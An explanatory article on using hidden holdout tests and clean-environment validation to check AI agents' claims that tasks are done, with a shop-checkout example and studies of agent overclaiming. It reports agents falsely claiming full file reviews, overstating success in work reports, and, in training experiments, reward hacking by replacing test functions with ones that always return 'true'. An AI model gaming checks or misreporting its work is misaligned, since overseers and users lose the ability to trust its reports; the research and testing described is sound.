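# Hidden holdouts and fresh validation as the last check on an AI agent's claim that a task is done

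## What hidden holdouts and fresh validation are

A hidden holdout is a set of tests that the people running an AI agent keep out of its reach and use only to judge its finished work. The agent may know the requirements behind those tests. In fresh validation, a separate process rebuilds the work in a clean environment and tests it there after the agent reports that the task is done. The two are usually used together, but a team can also rerun public tests on a clean machine, or run hidden tests in the agent's workspace without cleaning it first.

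An *agent* is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, for instance to edit files or run commands, with little human input. The software around the model is its *harness*. It supplies the tools, runs the loop and ends the task, usually when the model states that the work is complete. That statement is the *completion claim*. It is an *overclaim* if it overstates what the agent did or achieved. A *validator* is the program, model or person that carries out the fresh validation. Most of the research concerns coding agents, since software comes with tests that a machine can easily run, but the definitions also apply to other work. A validator could check a tax return or a translated contract in much the same way, provided somebody can state in advance what a good one looks like.

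### A worked example: the shop's checkout

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a coding agent to build the checkout. According to the written request, a coupon takes a percentage off an item's price, sales tax applies to the price after the coupon, and a refund returns whatever the customer paid for the item, including tax. These rules are the owner's *acceptance criteria*, the conditions the finished work must meet. Somebody then has to turn them into tests, short programs that run the code and compare the result with the expected one.

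The project comes with three tests that the agent can read and run any number of times. One applies a 20% coupon to a $100 jacket with no tax. Another charges 10% tax on the jacket with no coupon. The third refunds a jacket bought at full price with no tax. Tests like these, and any other criteria the agent can read or run while it works, are *visible checks*. The owner has also written a *hidden holdout*, a test stored on a different machine, in which a customer buys the jacket with the coupon, pays the tax, returns the jacket and should receive $88.

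The agent is the first to check its own work. It writes the checkout and a few tests, then runs the tests. Since one model wrote both, the same misreading of the request can end up in the code and the tests, and the tests then pass despite the mistake. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten coding agents on chains of 20 requests in real open-source projects. It found that the agents rely on tests they wrote themselves when they submit work, although passing those tests makes a hidden mistake only slightly less likely.

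The project's visible tests come next. Someone other than the agent wrote them, so they don't necessarily share its misreadings, but the agent can read the expected answers and keep editing until all three pass. It then claims that the task is done. In many teams, a reviewer (a colleague or a second model) then reads the change. The reviewer can object to things that no test covers, such as a confusing design, but often only reads the code and never uses the shop. A reviewer who rebuilds the project from scratch and tries it out is doing the validator's job. The validator comes last. It builds the submitted code in a new environment, runs the purchase and the return, and gives a verdict.

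Here is how a perfectly plausible checkout gets that far and then fails. The coupon function takes 20% off, the tax function adds 10%, and the checkout applies one after the other and charges the customer $88, as it should. The order record, however, keeps the item and the tax rate and drops the coupon. So the refund function goes back to the catalogue:

```python
def refund(order):
    price = catalogue[order.item]
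    return price * (1 + order.tax_rate)
```

| Test | Can the agent see it? | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupon alone | Yes | $80 | $80 |
| Tax alone | Yes | $110 | $110 |
| Refund of a full-price, untaxed jacket | Yes | $100 | $100 |
| Refund after coupon and tax | No | $88 | $110 |

Anyone with a coupon can now make $22 by buying a jacket and returning it. The flaw is in how the features interact, because the discount is never passed to the place the refund code reads from.

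The example is a small version of *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that gives coding agents 30 programming tasks. The tasks range from a parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). Each has a written specification, a visible test suite that checks features one at a time and a hidden suite that combines them. For a database, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups separately, and a hidden query does all three at once. The average task has 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call one of the failures they describe "feature isolation", in which the agent builds features that work alone but fail to share state, as happened with the jacket.

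### When a hidden test is fair, and what a gap means

A hidden test is fair only if the request already implies what it checks. The held-out suite from Zhao and colleagues meets this standard because it adds no requirement beyond the specification and the visible tests. Each task also comes with a reference program that passes both suites. The hidden test in the refund scenario is fair too, because the request stated the refund rule. If the test had also required a confirmation email that nobody had mentioned, it could have produced a *false rejection*, a verdict that correct work has failed.

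A passing reference program proves that the tests can be satisfied, but not that the request contains enough information to satisfy them, because the program's author may have known things the agent couldn't have known. Cuadron and Gupta therefore also had two models attempt each specification blind, and between them the models solved 78%. Cuadron and Gupta then checked the rest for behaviour that the tests required but the text left out, and either rewrote the specification or kept it as hard but fair. A shop owner won't do all this for one checkout, but has the same reason to wonder whether a competent stranger could have got it right from the request alone.

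The *holdout gap* puts a number on the difference between the two sets of tests:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

where each $s$ is a pass rate. The checkout passes three visible tests out of three and no hidden test out of one, so its gap is 100 percentage points. If the owner had written four hidden scenarios and the checkout had passed three of them, the gap would be 25.

Zhao and colleagues call this quantity the reward hacking gap and read any positive value as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests. *Reward hacking* means satisfying the measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to stand for. They reason that a program that met the specification would pass both suites, so a shortfall on the hidden one shows that the visible score overstated compliance. That inference is sound, but it doesn't establish why the agent fell short. *Countdown-Code*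 (2026), a testbed for studying how reward hacking emerges in training, holds that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of hacking. Its monitor flags a solution only if the code copies specific values out of the visible tests, or returns fixed answers that satisfy those tests and nothing else. By that standard, the agent that wrote the refund function made an ordinary mistake, while an agent that wrote "if the item is the jacket, return 80" would have hacked the test. The shop loses money either way, so the owner needs to know the size of the gap first, and then its cause.

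If nobody runs the hidden scenario, the faulty refund goes live as a *silent miss*, which is work submitted as complete that fails hidden tests without anyone being told. If the owner runs it and tells the agent that validation failed, the agent gets one more attempt, called a *repair round*. A repair can cause a *regression*, which is a test that used to pass but fails after a later change. For example, if the agent fixes the refund by making the tax function expect a coupon, the test for tax alone will crash. Cuadron and Gupta look for regressions by rerunning the hidden tests of every earlier request each time the agent submits work for a new one.

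### Three senses of "fresh"

"Fresh" validation can involve a clean environment, a validator without the agent's context, and cases the agent has not seen. People often mean only one of these, and each catches a different kind of fault.

Testing in a clean environment catches work that depends on setup missing from the project. Over a long session, an agent may install a package by hand, load tax rates into a database or leave a server running, and then forget to include any of this in the project. The checkout then works in the agent's environment but breaks on the shop's server. In the benchmark by Cuadron and Gupta, the agent works in one container, an isolated bundle of programs and files, and the grader runs in another. The grader receives only the history of saved versions that the agent committed to the project, so it tests the work without any files the agent never committed.

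Separating a validator from the agent's context helps keep it from inheriting the agent's assumptions. A model's context is the text it works from, including the request, its earlier reasoning and the output of its tools. The checkout agent's context may include a line saying that refunds equal the catalogue price plus tax, and a model that reviews the whole session may take that line for a rule. Human validators have the same problem, though ordinary test programs don't. A human or model validator should therefore get the request and the finished work without the agent's explanation of why the work is right.

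New test cases catch code that works only on the old ones. If the faulty checkout is built in a new container and a program with no access to the agent's session runs the three visible tests, the code still passes, because the agent had already tuned it to those tests. Only the refund scenario, which is a new case, exposes the bug.

### Why this check comes last

Part of the reason is that a scenario runs through many features in a row, and if the first one is broken, the rest of the scenario can't run. For example, a test that buys a jacket with a coupon and then returns it can't reach the return if the coupon function crashes. Kaner (2003), in *An Introduction to Scenario Testing*, had seen complex tests fail throughout a project while exposing only one or two new bugs at a time, so he advises testers to check each feature in isolation first.

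The other reason is that a pass is weaker evidence if the agent has already had feedback from the test. Any verdict the agent receives while it can still change the code is feedback, even if the test itself stays secret. Suppose the owner runs the refund scenario halfway through and tells the agent that the refund came to $110 when it should have been $88. Once the agent fixes this, the scenario has become a fourth visible check, and a later pass shows that the agent can correct a fault it was told about. To learn whether refunds work in general, the owner now needs a scenario the agent hasn't heard of, such as an order of two items with one returned. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) gives a strict rule for statistical models, which is to use the test set once. In practice, how much a holdout can be reused depends on how much each verdict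 reveals.

Using hidden test scores to choose between versions also leaks information, even if the agent gets no direct feedback from those tests. Zhao and colleagues run their agents inside search procedures, some of which keep or extend whichever candidate program scores best. Only scores from the visible suite guide the search. If held-out scores guided it too, the winning program would have been selected partly for passing the hidden tests, and its result on them would overstate how well it works.

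The check is "last" for a given completion claim, and a long project contains many such claims. Cuadron and Gupta, for example, run their grader 20 times per chain, once after each submission. In their main setting they withhold the verdicts from the agent, so the grading measures its work without influencing it.

### What the verdict does not cover

A pass means the validator tried certain cases and found no failure. Kaner (2003), in *What Is a Good Test Case?*, lists verifying that a product is correct among the things people want from testing, but says testing cannot do this because the product may still fail under conditions nobody tried. Cuadron and Gupta acknowledge that their own hidden tests measure correctness against fixed tests and leave out user intent, readability and readiness for production.

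The verdict also doesn't show whether the agent told the truth about its own steps. Suppose the closing message claims that the agent ran every test twice and checked the refund logic by hand. The agent may have done neither and still produced a correct checkout, so the validator passes the work and the false account goes unnoticed. An agent can also admit that it never tried a refund with a coupon, and the code fails. A validator can expose an overstated claim about the result, but catching one about the process requires the log of what the agent actually ran.

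These checks don't cover side effects either. If the agent deleted a colleague's files while producing a working checkout, a rebuild from the submitted code will look fine. Some tasks leave nothing to rebuild. When an agent has negotiated with a supplier by email, a validator can compare the resulting contract with the owner's terms, but it can't rerun the negotiation.

### Where the idea comes from

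The holdout comes from machine learning, which has long separated building from testing. *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments* (1962), an article in the *Bell System Technical Journal*, describes designing a recognition machine and then testing it on a different set of sample patterns. *Supervised Classification* (2017) lists estimating a classifier's error on the samples used to build it as a major mistake, and gives "holdout set" as another name for the independent test set. Machine-learning practitioners typically split their data at random, so the test score estimates the error rate on new data of the same kind. The analogy with agents is limited because the shop owner deliberately picked a refund scenario that combines features, so its failure is little help in estimating what share of real orders will go wrong.

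Acceptance testing by people who did not write the code comes from software development. Kaner defines a scenario test as one based on a story about how someone uses the program. The story should be credible and complex, its result should be easy to evaluate, and a failure should bother somebody with the power to get it fixed. Such a test checks a benefit from end to end, which tests of single features are not designed to do. In *Pattern*, an undated note on the same technique, Kaner classes a failure in such a test as a validation failure, meaning that the program misses its stated or implicit requirements. He wanted testers to use a good story to win arguments about which bugs to fix, and did not ask them to hide their scenarios from programmers. Hiding the tests is a practice from machine learning. The software company StrongDM combined the two when it began to keep end-to-end user stories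 outside the code its agents work on. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, compares this practice to a holdout set, and Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, compares it to aggressive testing by an outside quality team.

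## How often agents report unfinished or wrong work as done

An agent can misreport what it did in its closing message, or it can sincerely report wrong work as right, where "sincerely" means only that nothing in the agent's own records contradicts the claim. In the checkout example, the agent might write that it tested a refund with a coupon when it never ran that test. Or it might run every test it mentions, see them all pass and conclude that refunds work, while a customer with a coupon gets back $110 instead of $88.

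A hidden holdout catches the bad refund in both cases because it tests the code rather than the message. But it can expose misreported work only when the skipped step causes a fault in the result and a hidden test triggers that fault.

### Reviews that skip files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured misreporting with OverclaimBench, a benchmark of five jobs in which an agent reads a set of files and reports on them. The agent plans a software team's next stretch of work from its backlog, checks a collection of mathematical proofs, audits a billing service for security problems, reviews an infrastructure configuration, or decides whether a payments service is ready to ship. The files fit in every model's context window, and the prompt asks the agent to say how it scoped its review. The researchers didn't break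 any tools, withhold any files or tell the agent to hide anything. Twelve models were assigned each job 20 times, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

A file counts as "touched" if the run's log shows that the agent or one of its subagents (helpers given part of the job) received at least one line that appears nowhere else in the set. Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9% of the total. In 409 of these incomplete runs, the agent ended by explicitly claiming a complete review. In 213 the agent didn't mention the gap, and in 152 it admitted the gap. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs and about 55% of all runs.

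The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5 misled only by falsely claiming full coverage, which it did in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs. xAI's Grok-4.6 made that claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in 54.

The coverage rule is lenient because it counts a whole file as covered if the agent read one line of it. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. More reviews would count as unfinished under a stricter rule, so 67.9% is a low estimate for these five jobs. The 80.4% is less certain because it depends on the judgment of a language model. Claude Opus 4.8 received the agent's final report and the list of touched files, then classified the report as a false claim, an omission or an admission. Another judge might classify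 some of the false claims as omissions, or the reverse.

Both figures are best read as rates for jobs that are feasible but long and tedious, not for agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues built large, nested sets of files to require thoroughness, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the scenarios mainly by running them on Claude Opus.

### Planted defects as a holdout for work that is not code

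A sprint plan or a proof review can't be tested by running it, so Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each set of files before any agent saw them. They recorded which lines a reader needs in order to find each defect. They also checked that a model given only the relevant files reports the defect, and that it no longer does after they remove the defect. The list of defects serves as a hidden holdout for written reports, because the agent never sees it and a model judge compares the final report with it.

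| What the agent did | Planted defects it missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32%) |
| Falsely claimed a full review | 720 of 1,237 (58%) |
| Left the gap unmentioned | 273 of 650 (42%) |
| Admitted the gap | 367 of 478 (77%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap had the highest miss rate, partly because many of those admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. How much an agent read explains the misses much better than whether it was honest. Agents that had read every line they needed reported the defect 83.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the rest. An admission does, however, warn the user to keep looking.

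The same table allows a rough estimate of how well a holdout detects misreporting. Agents that falsely claimed a full review still reported 42% of the planted defects, so a validator that checked one defect per review would have passed about four in ten of these false claims. It would also have failed about a third of the reviews in which the agent had accessed everything. Those failures are fair, since the agent did miss a defect, but they don't show whether it described its work truthfully.

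Adding subagents does not solve the problem. In a further 1,200 runs on six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them raised the share of runs that touched every file. But among the reviews that still had gaps, between 83% and 100% per model did not disclose them, and for the Claude models that share was higher than without subagents. Within a model family, more capable models were no more likely to disclose their gaps.

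### Misreporting in everyday development

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They started from 1,221 passages that earlier researchers had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting, and kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent conceded. This left 339 claims that they could compare with the records and classify. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success, for instance by saying that a feature worked when the records did not show that it did. In the rest, the agent misreported what it had observed, credited evidence to the wrong source or gave a faulty technical explanation.

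That 69.3% describes the kinds of false claim that users catch, not how often agents make them. It is probably skewed towards overstated success, because developers notice a broken feature when they use it but may never challenge a false remark about which file an error came from.

To estimate prevalence, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of sessions and checked 435 work reports against the records. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). A claim counted as unfaithful if it went beyond the evidence or if the evidence contradicted it, and one such claim was enough to mark a long report, so the figure does not mean that 37% of the tasks failed. The sessions were ordinary work with no planted difficulty, so the result suggests that misreporting is not confined to tedious file reviews.

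One of their cases falls between misreporting and honest error. A user reported that a program's database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every instruction that began with a comment, and all of them did. The agent had made the edit it described but had no evidence that the edit worked. A validator that started the program with an empty database would have caught the fault without anyone having to judge whether the agent was sincere.

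A program can also compare the report with the log. Yang and colleagues built one, FaithDetector, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a checklist drawn from the cases above. On 419 of the sampled reports, it reached a macro-F1 of 93.06%, a score that penalises both missed and false detections and weights faithful and unfaithful reports equally. The same model scored about 13 points lower when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

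### Wrong code submitted as finished

Failure rates are common in agent research, but they don't show how often agents report wrong work as done, because an agent can fail and admit it. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) assembled 82 difficult tasks from 29 benchmarks, and the best agent they tested passed 28.0%. The other 72% can't be counted as false claims without checking what the agent said. Shi and colleagues note, for example, that GPT-5.4 tends either to deliver a solution quickly or to give up. They also examined 6,028 failed runs on hard tasks from a wider set of benchmarks. Most failures were wrong answers, faulty algorithms or regressions in hidden tests, and deliverables were only occasionally missing, so in most of these runs the agent had produced something that could pass for finished work.

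Counting false completion claims requires an independent check of each claim. Laksh Advani's workshop paper *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), as described by Yang and colleagues, does this on two benchmarks, tau2-bench and AppWorld. It compares the agent's closing statement or status field with the result of a program that checks the task. If the agent claims success but the program finds that the task failed, the claim is a "false success". This definition excludes reports that describe the process falsely but get the outcome right.

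Cuadron and Gupta pair completion claims with hidden test results on a larger scale. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, contains 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request arrives in a new conversation but builds on the code the agent left behind, so the agent can read its earlier work but doesn't remember writing it. The agent submits once it believes it has met the specification, and the submission serves as the completion claim. Hidden tests then check the code, but the agent doesn't see the results, and the next request follows whether or not the code passed.

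Across ten models, 8.6% of submissions contained a new failure. The rate ranged from 4.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 12.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. In roughly a quarter of the failures, the new feature worked but older behaviour broke, so a validator that tested only the latest request would have missed them.

### Reconciling 95%, 66–84% and 51%

Cuadron and Gupta report that agents complete 95% of requests taken one at a time, 66–84% of requests within chains and 51% of the chains. The figures differ mostly because each is based on a different definition of failure.

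| What counts as success | Range across the ten models |
|---|---|
| One request, on the developers' own verified code | 93–97% |
| One request in a chain, counting only new failures | 87–96% |
| One request in a chain, counting earlier failures that remain | 66–84% |
| A whole chain, judged on the final code | 39–67% |
| A whole chain with no failure at any point | 28–56% |

The paper's abstract gives the 95% figure without deriving it, but it is close to the success rate on the developers' own code. Within a chain of requests, the grader counts an unrepaired failure against every later request. Suppose an agent gets request 5 of 20 wrong, never fixes it, and does the other 19 correctly. The grader counts requests 1 to 4 as complete and requests 5 to 20 as incomplete, because a test from request 5 still fails after each of them. The agent therefore scores 20%, even though it did 95% of the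 requests correctly.

A chain demands that everything work at once. If an agent gets each request right with probability 0.95, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of 20 in a row is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

On average, agents completed just under 40% of chains without a failure, which is close to this estimate. The 51% figure is higher because it reflects only the final code, and agents sometimes repair an old mistake while working on something else.

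So the fall from 95% to 51% does not by itself show that early mistakes cause later ones, because 20 independent chances to make a mistake would produce a similar fall. The fall is a problem either way for a project owner who needs all 20 features to work, but checking after each request matters more if an early mistake also makes later work fail.

### What happens when the next request builds on a mistake

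Within the chains, agents introduced a new failure in 6.6% of requests when every earlier test passed and in 15.8% when something was already broken. The comparison is unfair because the broken projects tend to be further along and may contain harder requests. Cuadron and Gupta therefore had three of the models retry requests that came right after a silent miss, this time starting from the developers' correct code.

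| Model | Failed from the developers' code | Failed after a silent miss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% | 8.7 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% | 15.0 points |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% | 19.4 points |

Only the new request's own tests count toward these failures, so the old mistake is not counted twice. The effect may be small for Fable 5, whose 95% interval includes zero. It is substantial for the other two, with GPT-6 Astra failing about twice as often and Kimi K3 more than four times as often. The number of unrepaired mistakes also seems to matter. In chains that continued after a miss, the failure rate on new work was 8–12% once no mistake remained and 67–93% with five or more, though an agent with five open mistakes was already struggling.

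An agent's earlier code causes problems when it contains mistakes, not simply because an agent wrote it. When Cuadron and Gupta let models build on their own earlier code after it had passed every hidden test, the models' success rate on the next request was within 4 percentage points of their rate when building on the developers' code. But agents seldom fix their mistakes without prompting. Only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain of requests ever passed again, usually within one or two requests. Agents made more repairs when they were told only that verification had failed.

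One chain of requests shows how an agent can break its own work in good faith. Request 8 asked GPT-5.6 for three decorators, which are labels that a programmer puts above a function, in this case to register it as a command. Each had to work alone, and the agent's code passed. Request 9 asked that the decorators also work together on one function. In a new conversation, the agent saw in the project's history that the previous commit had added the decorators and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It rewrote two of them so that they no longer registered a function when used alone. The visible tests for that part of the project passed, and the agent submitted its work. The hidden test for request 9 also passed, but two tests from request 8 failed and stayed broken until the end of the chain. Cuadron and Gupta picked this case for its clarity, and five of the other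 nine models passed request 9 on the first attempt.

### What a passing test run tells the agent

The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but a passing run did little to predict whether the work was correct. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, against 8.6% for all submissions, which implies about 9% for those without a passing run. Of all the failures, 59% came after a passing run, so a team's harness that accepts "tests pass" as proof of completion would miss most of them.

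Cuadron and Gupta also compared 300 silent misses with 300 correct submissions from an earlier set of runs by five models. The agent's last test run had passed in 78% of the misses and 73% of the correct submissions. Agents had run the project's whole existing test suite in 85% of the misses and 80% of the correct submissions, so running it did not noticeably help either.

Tests that a model writes from the specification can also reject correct code. When Cuadron and Gupta had four models write test suites this way, the developers' correct code passed only 30–56% of the suites. Either the models misread the specifications or the specifications were ambiguous. In both cases, an agent that works until such a suite passes may be moving away from what the developers wanted.

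In at least 43 of the 300 silent misses, the agent submitted despite evidence that its work was wrong. Its own test output had named a test that later failed in grading, and the last mention of that test still showed a failure. The agent may have attributed the failure to an older problem, as agents sometimes do. In about a fifth of the misses, the agent's closing text didn't clearly claim success, partly because some models write little there. BOBA-Bench treats every submission as a claim of success, which suits a harness that does the same but slightly overstates how often agents explicitly say that wrong work is right.

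Some hidden tests are also faulty. A model judge re-ran the doubtful failures and attributed 795 of all 4,787 failures to a test that was stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. Excluding those 795 lowers the failure rate from 8.6% to about 7.2%. These labels are rough, since two model judges in an earlier round agreed on the specific cause only 55% of the time. When Shi and colleagues selected tasks for Harbor-Index, human reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. One test required log messages in a format that the instructions didn't specify.

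### Possible causes in training

None of these studies tests why agents misreport their work, but Smyth and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that training rewards a convincing report. A grader that reads only the final message can't distinguish a complete review from a claim of one, and may prefer a confident report to one that admits a gap. They cite OpenAI's explanation that an earlier model, o3, made false claims because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues point to a similar case in which a model trained to simulate software environments began adding assurances of success to its output. Its scores from a model judge rose, but its accuracy did not.

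The other hypothesis is that the training tasks were too easy. If finishing a task takes little effort, a model may always do what it reports during training, and so never learn the difference between finishing and saying that it has finished. That difference would show up only later, on long or tedious jobs.

The two hypotheses suggest different remedies. If graders are the problem, they should see the log as well as the report. If easy tasks are the problem, training needs tasks that take much more work to finish than to claim as finished. OpenAI has tried a related approach, training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work and still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. Without a version of the same models that skipped this training, we can't tell whether it failed or helped too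 little. Training on impossible tasks may also have little effect on how models report tedious ones.

Neither hypothesis explains the sincere mistakes well. Cuadron and Gupta argue that agents test what they wrote rather than what the user asked for, and they want developers to train models to recognise correct work as well as produce it. The models they tested were barely better than chance at recognising whether finished code was correct. Rewarding honest reports would not be enough, because an agent that misreads a request and writes tests to match its misreading finds no failure to report.

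## The case for withholding acceptance criteria from the agent

StrongDM makes software that controls access to databases and servers. In July 2025, three people there founded an AI team whose rules forbid people to write or review code. The team can therefore judge a program only by its behaviour. StrongDM's *Techniques* compares the code to a trained model's weights, whose correctness people infer from the model's behaviour.

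Ordinary tests proved a poor basis for that judgment. McCarthy, one of the three and the company's technology chief, recalls that the agents didn't get far until the team added tests, and then began taking shortcuts to pass them. One was a function that always returns "true", which passes a narrow test whatever the function was supposed to compute. He warns that when a test sits in the same codebase as the program, an agent can rewrite the test to match the code or rewrite the code to pass the test trivially. Navan Chauhan, another of the founders, gives the same warning in navan.dev's *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* and attributes the behaviour to optimisation rather than malice.

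*Countdown-Code* documents this kind of behaviour in small language models. The models had to combine a few numbers arithmetically to reach a target, and they could edit both the puzzle file and the test file. After training that rewarded a passing test, one model cheated in 96% of its attempts, almost always by replacing the checking function with one that returned "true". A smaller model cheated in 61% of its attempts, by changing the target to a number it could reach rather than editing the test. These rates don't carry over to commercial agents. The first model had also been trained on worked examples, 1.2% of which cheated, and without such examples six of the eight models in the study never learned to cheat.

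### StrongDM's scenarios and satisfaction score

The StrongDM team replaced tests with *scenarios*, the end-to-end user stories that it often stores outside the codebase. The word "often" matters, since it implies that the agents may be able to read some of them. A language model can judge how each run of a scenario went, and the team adds up the judgments in a score it calls *satisfaction*:

$$\text{satisfaction} = \frac{\text{runs that probably satisfy the user}}{\text{all runs observed, across all scenarios}}$$

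McCarthy explains that the team wanted a fraction rather than a pass or fail because much of its software contains language models. Such a program can respond well to a request once and badly the next time, so one run is weak evidence of how well it works.

One drawback of a fraction is that it can hide a scenario that always fails. Suppose the owner of the online shop runs ten scenarios ten times each. Nine always go well, but the refund after a coupon always comes out at $110 instead of $88. Satisfaction is 90%, which sounds tolerable, yet everyone who returns a discounted jacket gets $22 too much. If the owner adds ten easy scenarios, the score rises to 95% with the refund still broken. An owner who uses this score should also look at each scenario separately.

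The team does not appear to have published any measure of how well its method works. StrongDM's *Factory*, the index of the team's website, lists principles, techniques, products and the models in use, but no results. On the company blog, StrongDM describes a system that improves by running scenarios and correcting itself, but gives no figures. Willison saw working demonstrations when he visited in October 2025. The demonstrations are evidence that the method can produce running software, but they don't show how often the software is right. The most useful figure would be the share of scenario-passing changes that later failed for customers, compared with the same share for changes that passed only visible tests. Without that comparison, the case for hiding the scenarios depends on the reasoning behind it and on other people's experiments.

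### How visible checks lose their value

The reasoning applies even to an agent that never tries to cheat. Visible tests are a sample of the requirements, because even a small shop has more combinations of coupons, taxes and refunds than anyone will write tests for. If the agent's first draft passes 60% of the visible tests, and those tests are typical of what customers do, the draft probably handles about 60% of similar cases.

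After the visible tests run, the agent reads the failures and edits the code. Suppose the draft contains 20 faults and the visible tests reveal eight of them. The agent repairs those eight and every visible test passes, but 12 faults remain, and nothing has prompted the agent to look for them. Some repairs fix more than the test checks, since a correct discount formula works for every item in the shop. But an agent can also make the coupon test pass by writing a 20% discount into the code, and the test result is the same as if the code read the percentage from the coupon.

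Some harnesses also have the agent write several versions and keep the one that scores highest on the visible tests. A version that happens to suit those tests will beat one that is better overall but still fails a few of them. This happens even if no one is trying to game the tests.

By the time the agent has finished revising its code against the visible tests, wrong work is almost as likely as correct work to pass them all, so passing is weak evidence that the work is correct. The hidden pass rate is still a fair estimate of how the code handles cases like those in the hidden tests, because nobody edited the code after a hidden failure or chose a version for its hidden score.

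### How much a hidden pass is worth

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 submissions, of which 700 are correct. Correct submissions pass every test. Wrong submissions pass the visible tests 90% of the time, because the agent kept editing until those tests passed. The owner then checks the submissions that pass with either a strict holdout, which lets through 30% of the remaining wrong submissions, or a lenient one, which lets through 90%.

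| Submissions | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Passed the visible tests | 700 | 270 | 72% |
| Also passed the strict holdout | 700 | 81 | 90% |
| Also passed the lenient holdout | 700 | 243 | 74% |

The visible pass raises the owner's confidence by only two points. Such a small increase is plausible, because a passing test run barely changed the failure rate in the chains of requests that Cuadron and Gupta studied.

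The general formula is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{passes both}) = \frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.9 \times h}$$

where $h$ is the share of wrong work that passes the holdout, counting only work that has already passed the visible tests. If the holdout merely repeats the visible tests, $h$ is 1 and confidence stays at 72%, however well the owner hides it. So secrecy protects a holdout from the agent's edits but doesn't make it a good one. To be worth running, it has to fail differently from the visible tests, which means rejecting the wrong work that they accept.

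Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) criticises StrongDM on similar grounds. The same class of technology writes the code and judges the scenarios, so the agent and the judge may miss the same fault, and more varied scenarios will not fully remove the risk. In the formula, a shared blind spot pushes $h$ towards 1. If the judge misunderstands refunds as the agent does, it will accept the $110 even though the agent never saw the scenario. A test program that expects exactly $88 avoids the problem in this case, but somebody still has to work out the $88 correctly. The article adds that no industry standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score, so a customer told that a product scored 95% has nothing to compare it with.

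The example also assumes that correct work always passes, which real tests don't guarantee. If the strict holdout wrongly rejected 10% of the correct submissions, 630 correct and 81 wrong ones would pass, and confidence in a pass would drop only slightly, to 89%. Confidence in a failure would drop more, because 70 of the 259 submissions that failed the holdout would be correct. In more than a quarter of failures, the agent would be trying to repair something that already worked.

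Repeated attempts do more damage to a pass. StrongDM's *The Principles* has the agents' loop run "until the holdout scenarios pass (and stay passing)", which makes the holdout a stopping rule as well as a final check. Take a pessimistic case in which the agent gets five attempts at each task and never learns anything from a rejection, so that every wrong attempt has a fresh 30% chance of passing the holdout. The chance that at least one of the five gets through is

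$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

About 225 of the 270 wrong submissions would eventually pass, and the chance that a passing submission is correct would fall from 90% to 76%. Real agents repair some of their mistakes, so the real drop is probably smaller. But StrongDM's loop still selects to some extent for work that passes its scenarios, even if the agents never read one. To get a final check free of that selection, a team needs a few scenarios that it doesn't use to decide when the work stops.

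### What SpecBench measured

Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI used SpecBench to measure how far visible test scores overstate the quality of finished programs. SpecBench's hidden tests combine features that the visible tests check one at a time. The team did about 2,000 runs with three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode with several other models. Each agent worked inside one of three search procedures. Linear has the agent refine a single version repeatedly and submits the last one. Autoresearch also refines a single line of versions but keeps the one with the best visible score. AIDE lets versions branch and keeps extending the most promising branch.

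The agents' scores on the hidden tests varied widely, but in most settings their scores on the visible tests were close to full marks, so the visible scores hardly separated good programs from bad ones.

**Code size.** The gap tends to be larger on larger tasks. Zhao and colleagues looked at its 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeds. It grows by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program (28 in the paper's abstract). Along that trend, going from the smallest task, at 1,500 lines, to the largest, at 110,000, adds about 50 points:

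$$27 \times \log_{10}\left(\frac{110{,}000}{1{,}500}\right) \approx 50$$

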